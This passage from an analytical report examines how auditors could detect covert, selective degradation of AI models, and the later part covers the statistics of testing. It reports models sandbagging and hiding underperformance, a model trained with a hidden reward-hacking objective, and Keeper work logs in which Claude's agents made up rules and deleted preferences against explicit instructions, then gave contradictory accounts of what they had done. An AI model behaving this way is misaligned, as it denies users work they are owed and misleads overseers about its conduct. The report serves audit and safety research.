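Further training was the most effective method. The blue team trained a model on a single correct solution to a test task and measured how much its score on that test rose. A large gain from one example suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar's gains roughly matched its underperformance on each test, and the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was underperforming from 25% to 96%. The team had no time to apply the method to the computer-security challenges, so it cleared Oak. When the researchers applied it afterwards,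 Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Its actual underperformance was only about 13 points, so an auditor cannot use the gain to measure the size of the degradation.

Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the blue team kept it under suspicion. The trusted model also gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. A training gain can reveal unused ability, but a model can have unused ability because nobody has found the best way to use it.

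The training topic also matters. After training on a science question, Cedar gained 17 points on the computer-security challenges, because it sandbagged broadly. Training on other tests barely changed Oak's performance on its one restricted subject. An auditor looking for a narrow restriction therefore has to train the model on that subject, which is another reason for the claim to list narrow topics. A third kind of training, which taught models not to refuse harmful requests, did not improve any model's performance.

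Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on examples from a test of dangerous abilities, to remove any sandbagging, before they rely on the test. They think reliable detection needs more research. Retraining is sensible for a safety test, where the evaluator mainly needs to know what a model can do at its best. It doesn't help a customer much, because restoring the ability in a laboratory copy doesn't change the product. An auditor could still use the retrained copy as another reference system, with some caution because training can also improve a model that wasn't sandbagging.

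The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get, and that training may not be feasible for messy, open-ended tasks where nobody can supply a perfect solution. Research on new AI systems consists largely of such tasks. Even a good method can miss a restriction elsewhere in the serving stack, such as the June safeguard, if it examines only the weights.

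### The provider's records and its staff

An auditor who inspects the live configuration can examine the conduct statement directly. In June, the configuration presumably contained the classifier for detecting frontier model development and the intervention it activated. Routing logs alone would not have been enough, because Fable 5 still handled the affected requests itself. The auditor needs a record of every component that can alter an answer, including those that don't change which model responds.

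Visible restrictions are easier to count. According to an account on the website Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's API documentation now lists "frontier_llm" as a refusal category that harmless machine-learning work can trigger. An auditor could compare the number of these refusals in the provider's logs with the number of notices that test accounts received.

The main weakness of records is that the provider decides what to log and hand over. An auditor can check that they are complete by sending requests at times it chooses and tracing each one through the logs and the configuration in force at that moment. A component that changed an answer but appears nowhere in the records would be a serious finding. Records also contain little about a disposition that nobody intended, because no engineer will have written it down.

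Training records can reveal limits in the weights, and one experiment suggests how valuable they are. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting 52 fictional errors in their judgement. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing its objective. They had to explain the cause of one odd behaviour and list the others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed.

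The successful teams found the small part of the data that described the fictional errors. One researcher on the best team needed 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, though Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the data by meaning worked equally well. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and a real model may have no small set of documents that explains its fault. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, which made their job easier than that of an auditor who has to decide whether anything is wrong. Because every team had the same defective model, the exercise could not measure false alarms on models without defects.

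Outside reviewers already see some confidential material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its own assessment. A draft lets a reviewer check the company's reasoning, and in its 2026 review METR judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. But because a draft is still the company's account of its system, an auditor of the Model M claim would also have to examine the configurations and logs.

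Staff interviews mainly help the auditor decide where to look. Engineers can explain why a component exists, who approved it, whether an experiment stayed in production, and which changes never reached the official inventory. The auditor can also learn something by asking two people the same question separately. Interviews cannot show that a component is absent, because the staff interviewed may not know about it or may not want to disclose it. Neither auditing game tested interviews with developers, so neither provides a detection rate for them.

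Written representations are the provider's formal answers on matters that the auditor cannot fully observe, particularly intention and knowledge. Besides the one that ISAE 3000 requires about relevant information, the auditor of Model M would want signatures on these points:

- the inventory of components and training limits is complete
- nobody has exempted the auditor's accounts from a restriction
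- the provider has disclosed every allegation of covert degradation that it knows about

The people who sign a written representation should be responsible for the system and know how it works. Signing makes it harder for them to claim later that they misunderstood the question, and a refusal to sign would be informative. But a representation cannot replace other evidence that the auditor could reasonably expect to get. If a provider denies covert degradation in writing but refuses access to its logs, the auditor still has very little evidence. Even an honest provider can only vouch for what it knows, and its model may have a disposition to underperform that it hasn't discovered.

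### The allegations of November 2026

After the accusations of sabotage in late November 2026, the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon asked Anthropic to publish third-party benchmarks or audits showing that Claude does not sabotage machine-learning research. The accusers had some evidence, and its quality varied a lot.

**Side-by-side training runs.** Astropulse, who develops image models for pixel art, posted pictures from two of his models. The one he built with Claude's help still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one he built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean images after 4,000. Freedom Bunker reports that he also complained that Claude ignored explicit instructions and slowed his training runs. The comparison covers only one project, with one run each. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic objected that the Neon session "was started on top of Claude", so Neon may have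 benefited from earlier work. Even a fair comparison might show only that Neon is better at this task.

Astropulse could have made a much stronger case by starting both models from the same files and instructions, repeating the runs, and adding a project unrelated to machine learning as a control. Arbus asked him for session identifiers, which could be more useful than the pictures because an auditor inside the company could use them to look up which components acted on each session. Astropulse said he was collecting the material.

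Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, had Neon, a rival model, audit his company's code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and had intentionally sabotaged a model that estimates IQ. Another developer asked Neon to find "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and Neon classified 142 of 413 changes as "security theater". Both requests told Neon what to find. The agent that saw plausible deniability in Baobab's score was also looking for sabotage, and it made the same kind of mistake.

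A code review can establish that a rule is in the code, which anyone can then check, but the code alone doesn't show what was intended. A fairer test would mix code by Claude, other models and people, remove the names, and ask the reviewer to find faults without mentioning sabotage. A third complaint shows why this comparison is needed. A game developer blamed Claude for 58 unwanted policies in his product, but the audit he posted attributed about 40 of them to AI agents and the rest to colleagues or to defaults that nobody had built yet.

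**Confessions.** One user who pressed Claude about the Keeper case got the reply "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", but the model added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Claude presumably knew only what that user had told it about the case. Drew Breunig argued on his blog that questioning a model about its own actions proves nothing. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which relays TechCrunch's report, explains his reasoning that a chatbot almost always apologises after a bad session, even if it made the right decision. Soha adds that Breunig considers such questioning a poor way to find faults.

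In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to three kinds, including having been trained to underperform strategically on certain tests, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B falsely admitted to six. An auditor should therefore give a confession almost no weight as proof, though it can still be a lead. In the hidden-objective audit, some prompts got the model to reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models, and the teams could check that against the training data.

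**Work logs.** Keeper's logs are the best evidence that the accusers produced, because Claude and the staff wrote them while the work was going on. Kozloski's timeline, as Freedom Bunker gives it, begins in October:

- On 20 October, Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep every appearance preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about an hour and a half, its helper agents had shelved ethnicity as a "protected trait" and added skin tone.
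- On 22 October, Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, an agent fixing the code deleted them.
- On 19 November, Claude drafted a message to the lead saying that every preference was included. Eleven minutes later it noted that one in seven sampled members had no usable appearance preferences left.

Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The logs suggest that Claude committed serious faults by departing from an explicit instruction and giving contradictory accounts of what it had done. But they don't support everything Kozloski claimed. The commentator Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer "the fix drops those preferences" and had noted it in one line of the summary that went with the code. Kozloski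 replied that nobody had asked for the rule.

The published record is also incomplete. One of Keeper's engineers compiled the timeline, Neon summarised it, and the company released four redacted exhibits. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that Kozloski had not released logs for the alleged sabotage of the IQ model, though he offered to show his evidence to independent researchers over a shared screen. An auditor would want complete sessions selected by someone other than the accuser.

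Claude introduced the skin-tone rule in October, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and the code change lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author. The limits on AI research that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2 therefore can't explain the rule.

Anthropic's explanation is "overcaution", the attachment to self-made rules that Arbus also blamed for unfinished work. He said it occurs both outside machine learning and in Anthropic's internal work. Keeper's logs fit this explanation fairly well, since one agent's rule passed to others that treated it as settled. The logs fit the claim of deliberate sabotage of AI research less well, because matchmaking preferences have little to do with building frontier models. But the overcaution explanation comes from the accused company, and it doesn't necessarily account for Astropulse's case or the others.

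An auditor could test whether overcaution is the cause. If it is, Claude should invent rules that contradict its instructions about as often in ordinary programming as in AI research, and Opus 5.5 should do so about as often as Fable 5.2, even without the training limits. Arbus also said that users can ask Claude to review and remove the rules it made for itself, so performance should recover when they do. A loss that occurs only in AI research and remains after Claude removes its rules would suggest another cause, though both causes could be present at once.

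Even if Arbus is right, some of this behaviour may be selective degradation, because a model that overrides its instructions mainly on tasks involving protected traits is performing worse on a particular topic.

### Why concealment resembles fraud

Financial auditors distinguish fraud from error by intent. They are more likely to miss fraud, because people who commit it may falsify records, withhold documents or agree on a false story. An auditor of an AI model faces the same difficulty when the provider deliberately hides a restriction. The people who know most about the restriction also control most of the evidence, and they could leave the restriction out of the inventory or switch it off for accounts that look like the auditor's. When a bug lowers performance, by contrast, the engineers have no reason to hide the logs and will probably help find it.

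Experiments suggest that audits are less reliable when misbehaviour is concealed. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. In AISI's trial game, where the red team made only a token effort to deceive, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. When the red team made a serious effort, the blue team raised false alarms about every benign model. These results aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and models differed, but an auditor who has validated a method only on open misbehaviour should not assume that it will find concealed misbehaviour.

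The analogy with fraud has limits, because hiding a restriction from users may be lawful and the provider may sincerely believe it makes the world safer. Anthropic described its June safeguard in the system card from the first day, so an auditor would have known to look for it. The analogy is closest when a provider hides a component from the auditor as well as from users, or signs a representation it knows to be false.

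Professional scepticism is the auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically, without presuming that the client is dishonest. Financial auditors start by locating the risk, asking who has a motive to commit fraud, who has the opportunity, and how they might justify it to themselves. Anthropic has publicly given reasons for limiting help with frontier AI development, can do so invisibly, and has done so once. An auditor of Anthropic should therefore spend much more effort on pretraining pipelines, training infrastructure and chip design than on subjects where nobody has a reason to interfere.

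The auditor should also collect evidence sceptically, by testing without warning from accounts that the provider can't connect to it, and by extracting the logs itself instead of accepting a prepared selection. It should be sceptical of the accusers too, some of whom asked a rival company's model a leading question, and of its own first impressions. In AISI's game, the probes repeatedly gave raised scores for Cedar, but the blue team cleared it because the transcripts looked normal.

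Suppose the auditor of Model M finds a hidden steering vector, like the 2-point one imagined earlier, that the provider deliberately left off its inventory. The outcome statement still holds, but the auditor now knows that the provider falsely represented the inventory as complete, and has to reconsider all other evidence that depended on the provider's honesty.

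## How much testing supports a negative finding

Suppose an auditor gives Model M and Reference R 100 tasks each on accelerator design, and each system solves 80. The observed gap is zero, but this is weak evidence for the outcome statement, because with so few tasks the 95% upper limit on the true gap is about 9 points, nearly twice the tolerance.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, warns biologists against reading a non-significant result as evidence that there is no effect. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, so it can produce evidence against that assumption but not for it. *Replication of null results* points out that a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect still misses it 20% of the time, and smaller studies miss it more often. If auditors accepted "no significant difference" as a clean result,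 providers would have a reason to pay for as few tests as possible.

### Non-inferiority testing

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or less toxic drug works about as well as the existing one. They use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the new drug is worse by at least a stated margin unless the data show otherwise. For Model M, the margin is the 5-point tolerance. The auditor calculates a confidence interval for the gap (the range of true gaps reasonably consistent with the results) and clears the topic only if the whole interval lies below 5 points, the same rule the European Medicines Agency applies to drug trials. An interval wholly above 5 points shows a breach, and one that includes 5 leaves the question open. A small test produces a wide interval, so too little testing makes it harder for the provider to get the topic cleared.

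The approximate number of tasks needed is

> *n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*r*(1 − *r*) + *m*(1 − *m*)] ÷ (*T* − *d*)²

Here *n* is the number of independent tasks for each system, or each "arm" of the comparison. *r* and *m* are the expected success rates of Reference R and Model M, *T* is the tolerance, and *d* is the true gap the auditor expects, *r* − *m*. The values *a* and *b* come from the normal distribution. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of clearing a system whose gap is exactly 5 points, *a* is 1.645. If the auditor wants an 80% chance of clearing a system with no gap, *b* is 0.842.

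With both success rates at 80%, (1.645 + 0.842)² is about 6.18 and the square bracket is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so their product is 1.98. Dividing by 0.05² gives about 790 tasks per arm, and dividing by 0.02² gives about 4,950. As a check, *artbin* (Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues, 2023) describes a sample-size program for clinical trials that gives 457 patients per group when the success rates are 90% and the other assumptions match the 0.05 case. The formula above gives 445. The results differ because the program estimates the variance slightly differently.

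Each row after the first in this table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Tasks per arm |
|---|---|
| Both systems succeed on 80% of tasks, tolerance of 5 points | 790 |
| Tolerance of 2 points | 4,950 |
| Both systems succeed on 50% of tasks | 1,240 |
| Model M is truly 2 points worse | 2,280 |
| Error of 2.5% instead of 5% | 1,000 |

The 80%, which statisticians call "power", is the chance that a provider with no gap passes, not the chance of detecting a gap, which auditors usually care about more. A system that is 5 or more points worse fails to get clearance at least 95% of the time, however many tasks the auditor uses, so extra tasks mainly protect honest providers from an inconclusive result. The 95% figure holds only if the auditor fixes the number of tasks in advance or uses a test designed for repeated checking, because stopping at the first favourable result raises the chance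 of clearing such a system.

The figure of 790 is optimistic for a real audit. Researchers usually plan non-inferiority trials on the assumption that the two treatments are equally good, according to the guide *Through the looking glass*. But two versions of an AI model could easily differ by a point or two for innocent reasons. If Model M were truly 2 points worse, which the claim allows, it would have only about a 43% chance of passing with 790 tasks per arm. The claim also lets the auditor use tasks on which Reference R succeeds less than 80% of the time, and results vary more when success rates are near 50%. Tasks that trigger a restriction notice don't count, so if 10% of tasks trigger one, the auditor has to start with about 880 per arm to have 790 left.

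Medicine doesn't offer much support for a particular tolerance. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among 58 trials that stated it as a difference in proportions. A 5-point tolerance looks fairly strict by comparison, but 8 points would be hard to justify here, because a patient who accepts a slightly less effective drug usually gets something in return, such as fewer side effects, while a customer whose model is secretly worse gets nothing.

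### Running the same tasks on both systems

The formula treats the two arms as separate samples. An auditor can do better by giving both systems the same tasks and comparing them one task at a time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed this approach at Amazon to check whether methods for running models more cheaply make them worse. They use a version of McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one system solves and the other fails. If the systems are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one. If the modified system fails far more of them than it solves, that is evidence of degradation.

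One experiment tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, with some of its intermediate results stored at lower numerical precision. Across 25,282 questions, its score fell by 0.79 percentage points. Only one version answered correctly on about 2,280 questions, the original on roughly 1,240 and the modified version on 1,040. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 17 times in a million. The degradation is almost certainly real, but the upper limit on its size is about 1.1 points, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point tolerance. An auditor can therefore find a real difference and still support the outcome statement, and should report both.

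When the auditor runs each task on both systems and the systems are equally good, the auditor can replace the bracket in the sample-size formula with the share of tasks on which they disagree. At 10% disagreement, the auditor needs about 250 tasks instead of 790 per arm, and at 20% about 500. This reduction disappears if the systems disagree as often as two unrelated systems with the same success rates would, so the auditor should measure disagreement in a small pilot before choosing the sample size.

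A model's results can vary between runs even when nobody has degraded it. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model again, 1.3% of its results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%, because computers round numbers slightly differently when they do the same calculation in a different order. They also cite research by Yuan and colleagues in which such changes moved the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. A customer who asks the same question twice and gets a worse answer the second time therefore has very little evidence that the model was degraded.

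The auditor can measure this background variation by comparing a system with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this for a test of whether further training changes a model's behaviour. Each of 40 model configurations answered the same questions twice, and 2 of the 40 comparisons wrongly showed a difference, about what a 5% error rate predicts. However, the readings for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. That is large relative to a 5-point tolerance, so an auditor should run Model M and Reference R at the same time and on matching equipment wherever possible.

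### Repeated answers to one task

If an auditor short of questions asks each of 100 questions eight times, the 800 results are not independent. A model that can't answer a question will probably fail most of the eight attempts, so the later attempts add little information about how it does on the topic as a whole. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes the statistician Miller's warning that pooling such answers breaks the assumption of independent draws. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the error from the differences between questions.

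The loss of information depends on how similar the answers to each task are. The usual measure is the design effect, 1 + *ρ*(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of answers per task and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With eight answers per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so the 800 results give about as much information as 178 independent tasks. With a correlation of 1, they give only as much as 100.

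Rewording a question doesn't make it a new one either. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its job needed, had another model word each one six different ways, and treated the result as 30 units of evidence, not 180. The smallest change he could reliably detect was about 3 points in a model that almost always gave the same kind of answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Similarly, the auditor of Model M draws tasks from a published specification, and if a program generates 800 tasks from 20 templates, they could provide much less evidence than 800 independent tasks.

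Repeats still reduce the noise in each task's result. Most of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons came from the models' own randomness, and very little came from the AI model that graded the answers. The auditor should therefore usually spend money on more tasks first, then on repeats, and last on a better grader.

Very long tasks are difficult to collect in these numbers. An auditor who could run only 50 research projects per system could not rule out a 13-point gap, even if both systems succeeded 80% of the time. The formulas also use a normal approximation, which becomes unreliable in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against relying on the central limit theorem, which justifies this approximation, with fewer than a few hundred data points. Exact calculations are available for small samples, but they can't make up for having too few tasks.

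### Testing many topics

An auditor who doesn't know where to look might run an ordinary significance test on each of 50 topics. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor should expect 2.5 false alarms even if nothing is wrong with the system. The chance of at least one is about 92% if the tests are independent.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 50 topics would then have to pass a threshold of 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026) applied this correction to 529 comparisons of one user's work with two versions of Claude, and 21 remained significant. Without a correction, chance alone would have produced about 26 apparently significant results. The auditor has to count every test they ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing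 models, applies its corrections to all comparisons so that users can't correct only for the ones they report.

A stricter significance threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more degradations. With 790 tasks per arm, an auditor has about a 77% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% on one topic at the 5% threshold, but only about a 24% chance at 0.1%. A missed degradation is usually the more serious mistake in an assurance engagement, so it's better to use the uncorrected tests as a screen and retest the flagged topics with new tasks. A second test at 5% would reduce the expected number of false alarms from 2.5 to about 0.1. The second sample should be larger than the first, because otherwise one of the two tests would often miss a real degradation.

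Pooling all 50 topics avoids running many separate tests, but it can hide a restriction that affects only a few topics. Kübler and colleagues found in simulations that a pooled test works best when every topic gets slightly worse, and a test of the largest single drop works best when only one does. One compressed version of Llama may be a real example. The pooled test found nothing unusual (chance would produce such a result 21% of the time), but the figure for the single-drop test was 1.4%. That could still be a false alarm, since they tested 17 variants. An auditor looking for selective degradation should nevertheless plan for the single-drop test, because the degradation may be limited to one topic.

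The outcome statement in the Model M claim is true only if all fifteen comparisons are within the tolerance. If one topic in one tier breaches it, the auditor will clear all fifteen at most 5% of the time, so the error rate needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But a model with no gaps must also pass all fifteen. If each comparison has 80% power and they are independent, the chance of this is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. Raising it to 80% requires about 98.5% power for each comparison, which takes about 1,870 tasks per arm. Model M would have to attempt roughly 28,000 tasks in total. Pairing would reduce this considerably, but a provider that wants a clean result on every topic in every tier should still expect to need a very large test.

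### Finding rare triggers

None of these sample sizes helps if the tasks don't trigger the intervention. Goldman reported an estimate that Anthropic's June safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, the chance that a random sample of *n* requests includes at least one affected request is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)*ⁿ*. That chance is only about 21% for a sample of 790, and reaching 95% takes about 10,000 requests.

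Encountering the safeguard once would not establish a gap either, because a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks gives plenty of poor answers without it. To collect 790 affected requests by random sampling, the auditor would need to sample about 2.6 million requests. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so an auditor sampling by organisation would need at least 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of including an affected one. Outsiders can't draw either sample, because only the provider has the traffic.

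Sampling by topic requires far fewer tasks. If the auditor suspects degradation on pretraining pipelines and the safeguard acts on every request about them, 790 tasks on that topic are enough for the 5-point test. If the safeguard's classifier recognises only half of those requests, the average gap halves, so an 8-point loss on affected answers would appear as 4 points and fall within the tolerance. The larger weakness is that this method works only for topics the auditor thought of. An auditor who tested only the five topics in the Model M claim would miss a hidden restriction on battery chemistry.

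The trigger may be something other than a topic, such as how long a session has been idle. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming tool worse in March and April 2026. One was a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, after which Claude kept losing its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause. A test suite that used only fresh sessions would not have triggered it, however many tasks and topics it covered. Another change, an instruction to write shorter answers, passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. By Anthropic's account the harm was accidental, but a deliberate restriction could use the same kinds of trigger.

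Settings can matter just as much. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched on, the rates at which the two models turned down extra resources and influence differed by 1.2 points. The 95% interval for that difference extended to only 3.2 points in the harmful direction, so the model would have passed a 5-point non-inferiority test. With reasoning switched off, the same model did 30 points worse. Kaplan measured behaviour rather than ability, but in tests of either, a precise result for one setting can be badly wrong for another.

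A sensible auditor would spend most of the budget on the listed topics and use the provider's inventory to choose other triggers to test, such as account type, session length and reasoning effort. A smaller random sample from the logs could catch common problems that nobody anticipated.

### Zero failures in *n* trials

Some checks have a simple pass or fail result, and the auditor hopes for no failures. For example, the auditor might trigger a disclosed restriction 300 times and see a notice every time. This doesn't prove that the notice always appears. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the exact 95% upper bound:

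> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 300 clean trials, the bound is 0.99%. A convenient approximation is 3/*n*, which gives 1%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is slightly too cautious in small samples. After 10 clean trials, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. The same calculation applies to rare triggers, so it takes 10,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 0.03%.

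The bound applies only to the kinds of cases the auditor sampled. If all 300 trials used one tier or one way of triggering the restriction, the bound does not cover other tiers or triggers. The 1% figure also depends on the auditor recognising every failure. A missing notice is easy to see, and so is a component that appears in a request's log but not in the provider's inventory. But if a check detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 2%.

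A covertly weakened answer is hard to recognise because it can look like an ordinary mistake. So reading 10,000 answers and finding none that seems sabotaged doesn't show that fewer than 0.03% were sabotaged. The zero-failure bound is useful for the disclosure statement and for checking the provider's records, but supporting the outcome statement requires comparing success rates.

### The BridgeBench retest

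A public dispute in April 2026 shows how a comparison can go wrong. BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced on 12 April that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", or deliberately weakened. The post, quoted in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026), gave the model's accuracy as 83.3% the week before and 68.3% on the retest, a fall from second to tenth place.

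The software researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the earlier run had used 6 tasks and the retest 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single fabricated answer. BridgeMind hadn't repeated the runs. VentureBeat reports that a community note on the post made the same objection about the task sets. If the earlier run had only those six tasks, its score on them should be the 83.3% that BridgeMind announced, not 87.6%. Calcraft was probably using a different measure, but neither article explains the discrepancy.

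The 15-point fall is therefore not evidence of degradation, because the added tasks may have been harder. The 2.2-point fall comes from a fairer comparison, but six tasks are far too few to settle anything. If the tasks were independent and pass-or-fail, with an 80% success rate, the standard error of the difference between two runs would be about 23 points. BridgeBench seems to give partial credit, which would reduce the error, but nobody can tell by how much without repeated runs. Critics could reasonably say that BridgeMind had not shown a decline, but they couldn't conclude from its data that Claude was unchanged.

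Claude Code had become worse that spring, as users complained and Anthropic later admitted. But according to the dates Anthropic gives, none of the three changes responsible was in effect on the day of the retest. Anthropic had reversed one by 7 April and fixed the idle-session bug on 10 April, and it didn't introduce the instruction to write shorter answers until 16 April. Anthropic also says that the changes never affected the API, which BridgeMind may have been using. The most widely shared number in the dispute was therefore probably unrelated to the decline.

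## Limited and reasonable assurance applied to the claim

Before testing Model M, the auditor and the provider must agree whether the report will give limited or reasonable assurance. The choice sets how much risk of a wrong clean conclusion the auditor may accept, and therefore how much work the auditor must do and how strongly they can word the result.

### The requirements of each level

For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires the auditor to reduce engagement risk to "an acceptably low level". Limited assurance allows more risk, as long as the assurance is meaningful, which means it is likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". It can fall anywhere from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports on Model M could rest on very different amounts of work. The auditor also has to consider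 how much a wrong conclusion would harm readers, because if the harm is serious enough, only reasonable assurance is meaningful. A company choosing a model to help build its training infrastructure could need reasonable assurance for this reason, since months of weakened help might cost it far more than an audit.

Criteria must meet the same test of suitability for limited and reasonable assurance. A provider therefore can't make up for the vagueness of the claim "not selectively degraded" by asking for limited assurance.

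Much of the difference in work between the two levels concerns the provider's controls. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires the auditor to evaluate the design of the controls behind the provider's statement and to do more than interview staff when confirming that those controls exist. The auditor must also test whether the controls work if the audit relies on them or if other procedures can't supply enough evidence. The second condition probably applies to Model M's conduct statement, because no amount of grading answers could show that nobody had installed a weak steering vector. For limited assurance, the auditor must consider how the provider prepared its statement, but can rely more on interviews and on checking whether figures look as expected, and can examine fewer items.

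In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor may use more aggregated data, such as quarterly figures instead of monthly ones. Aggregation could hide a narrow restriction, so an auditor of selective degradation should save effort in some other way, for example by running fewer tasks on each topic.

An auditor must follow up suspicious findings at either level of assurance. In a limited engagement, an auditor who comes to believe the statement may be materially wrong must do more work until they can conclude that it probably isn't, or determine that it is. In a reasonable engagement, the auditor must revise the risk assessment and change the planned work accordingly. The IAASB gives the example of a test that finds a 9% error rate when the criteria allow 10%. The result is within the limit, but so close that more work may be necessary. The same would apply to an auditor who measured a 4.5-point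 gap on accelerator design against the 5-point tolerance.

The provider can't easily escape this duty by downgrading the engagement halfway through. The auditor may agree to change the terms only with reasonable justification, and must not disregard evidence already collected. If a provider asked for limited assurance after the first topics went badly, the auditor would still have to count those results against it.

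### The wording, and how it differs from "we found nothing"

An auditor giving reasonable assurance on Model M's outcome statement could write:

> In our opinion, the provider's statement that Model M's success rate was within 5 percentage points of Reference R's is fairly stated, in all material respects.

For limited assurance, the same auditor would write:

> Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the provider's statement is materially wrong.

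A limited assurance conclusion requires more than informal testing, though it sounds much like what a researcher might post after an afternoon of trying to catch the model underperforming. The researcher needs no criteria or plan, can stop at any time, and doesn't have to follow up an odd result. The auditor must first identify where the statement is most likely to be wrong and design procedures for those areas. Even if no area stands out, the IAASB requires enough work to make the assurance meaningful. The auditor must also describe the work in the report, usually in more detail than for reasonable assurance, because a reader can't interpret "nothing has come to our attention" without knowing where the auditor looked. It may be appropriate to list procedures that the auditor left out. For Model M, it would be useful to include "we did not examine the training records".

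### The audit risk model

The IAASB describes three components of engagement risk. Inherent risk is how prone the statement is to be materially wrong before anyone applies controls. Control risk is the risk that the provider's controls fail to prevent or correct the error. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it. Auditors often multiply the three, which gives a simple model:

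> *E* = *P* × (1 − *W*)

Here *E* is engagement risk, *P* is the pre-audit risk that a material departure exists and the provider's controls have missed it, and *W* is the auditor's detection power. Suppose the chance of a material departure without any controls is 60%, and the controls miss half of these. Then *P* is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the auditor wants *E* to be 5%, the chance of missing a departure can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or about 17%, so *W* must be at least about 83%.

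The table gives the power needed at other values of *P*, for a 5% target and for a looser 15% target that an auditor might choose for limited assurance.

| Pre-audit risk | Power needed for a 5% target | Power needed for a 15% target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | None |
| 30% | 83% | 50% |
| 60% | 92% | 75% |
| 100% | 95% | 85% |

These targets are only illustrations. The IAASB sets no percentages for either level, holds that auditors cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance, and treats assessing risk as a matter of judgement. The top right cell shows why an auditor shouldn't apply the arithmetic mechanically. If the pre-audit risk is already below the target, the arithmetic would allow a clean report without any audit work, but the requirement for meaningful assurance rules this out.

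An auditor who hasn't tested the controls has little basis for assuming that they catch half of all departures. In the example, *P* would then be 60%, and the auditor would need 75% power instead of 50% to reach even the looser target. Deliberate concealment has a similar effect, because the people hiding a restriction may also run the controls. *W* has to be the power to find departures that the controls missed, which are probably harder to find than average.

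### What a clean report leaves uncertain

Engagement risk is the chance, estimated before the work starts, that the statement is wrong and the auditor clears it anyway. Someone reading a clean report wants a slightly different number, the chance that the statement is wrong given that the auditor has cleared it. Call this *Q*. It also depends on *F*, the chance that the auditor withholds a clean report when the statement is true:

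> *Q* = *P*(1 − *W*) ÷ [*P*(1 − *W*) + (1 − *P*)(1 − *F*)]

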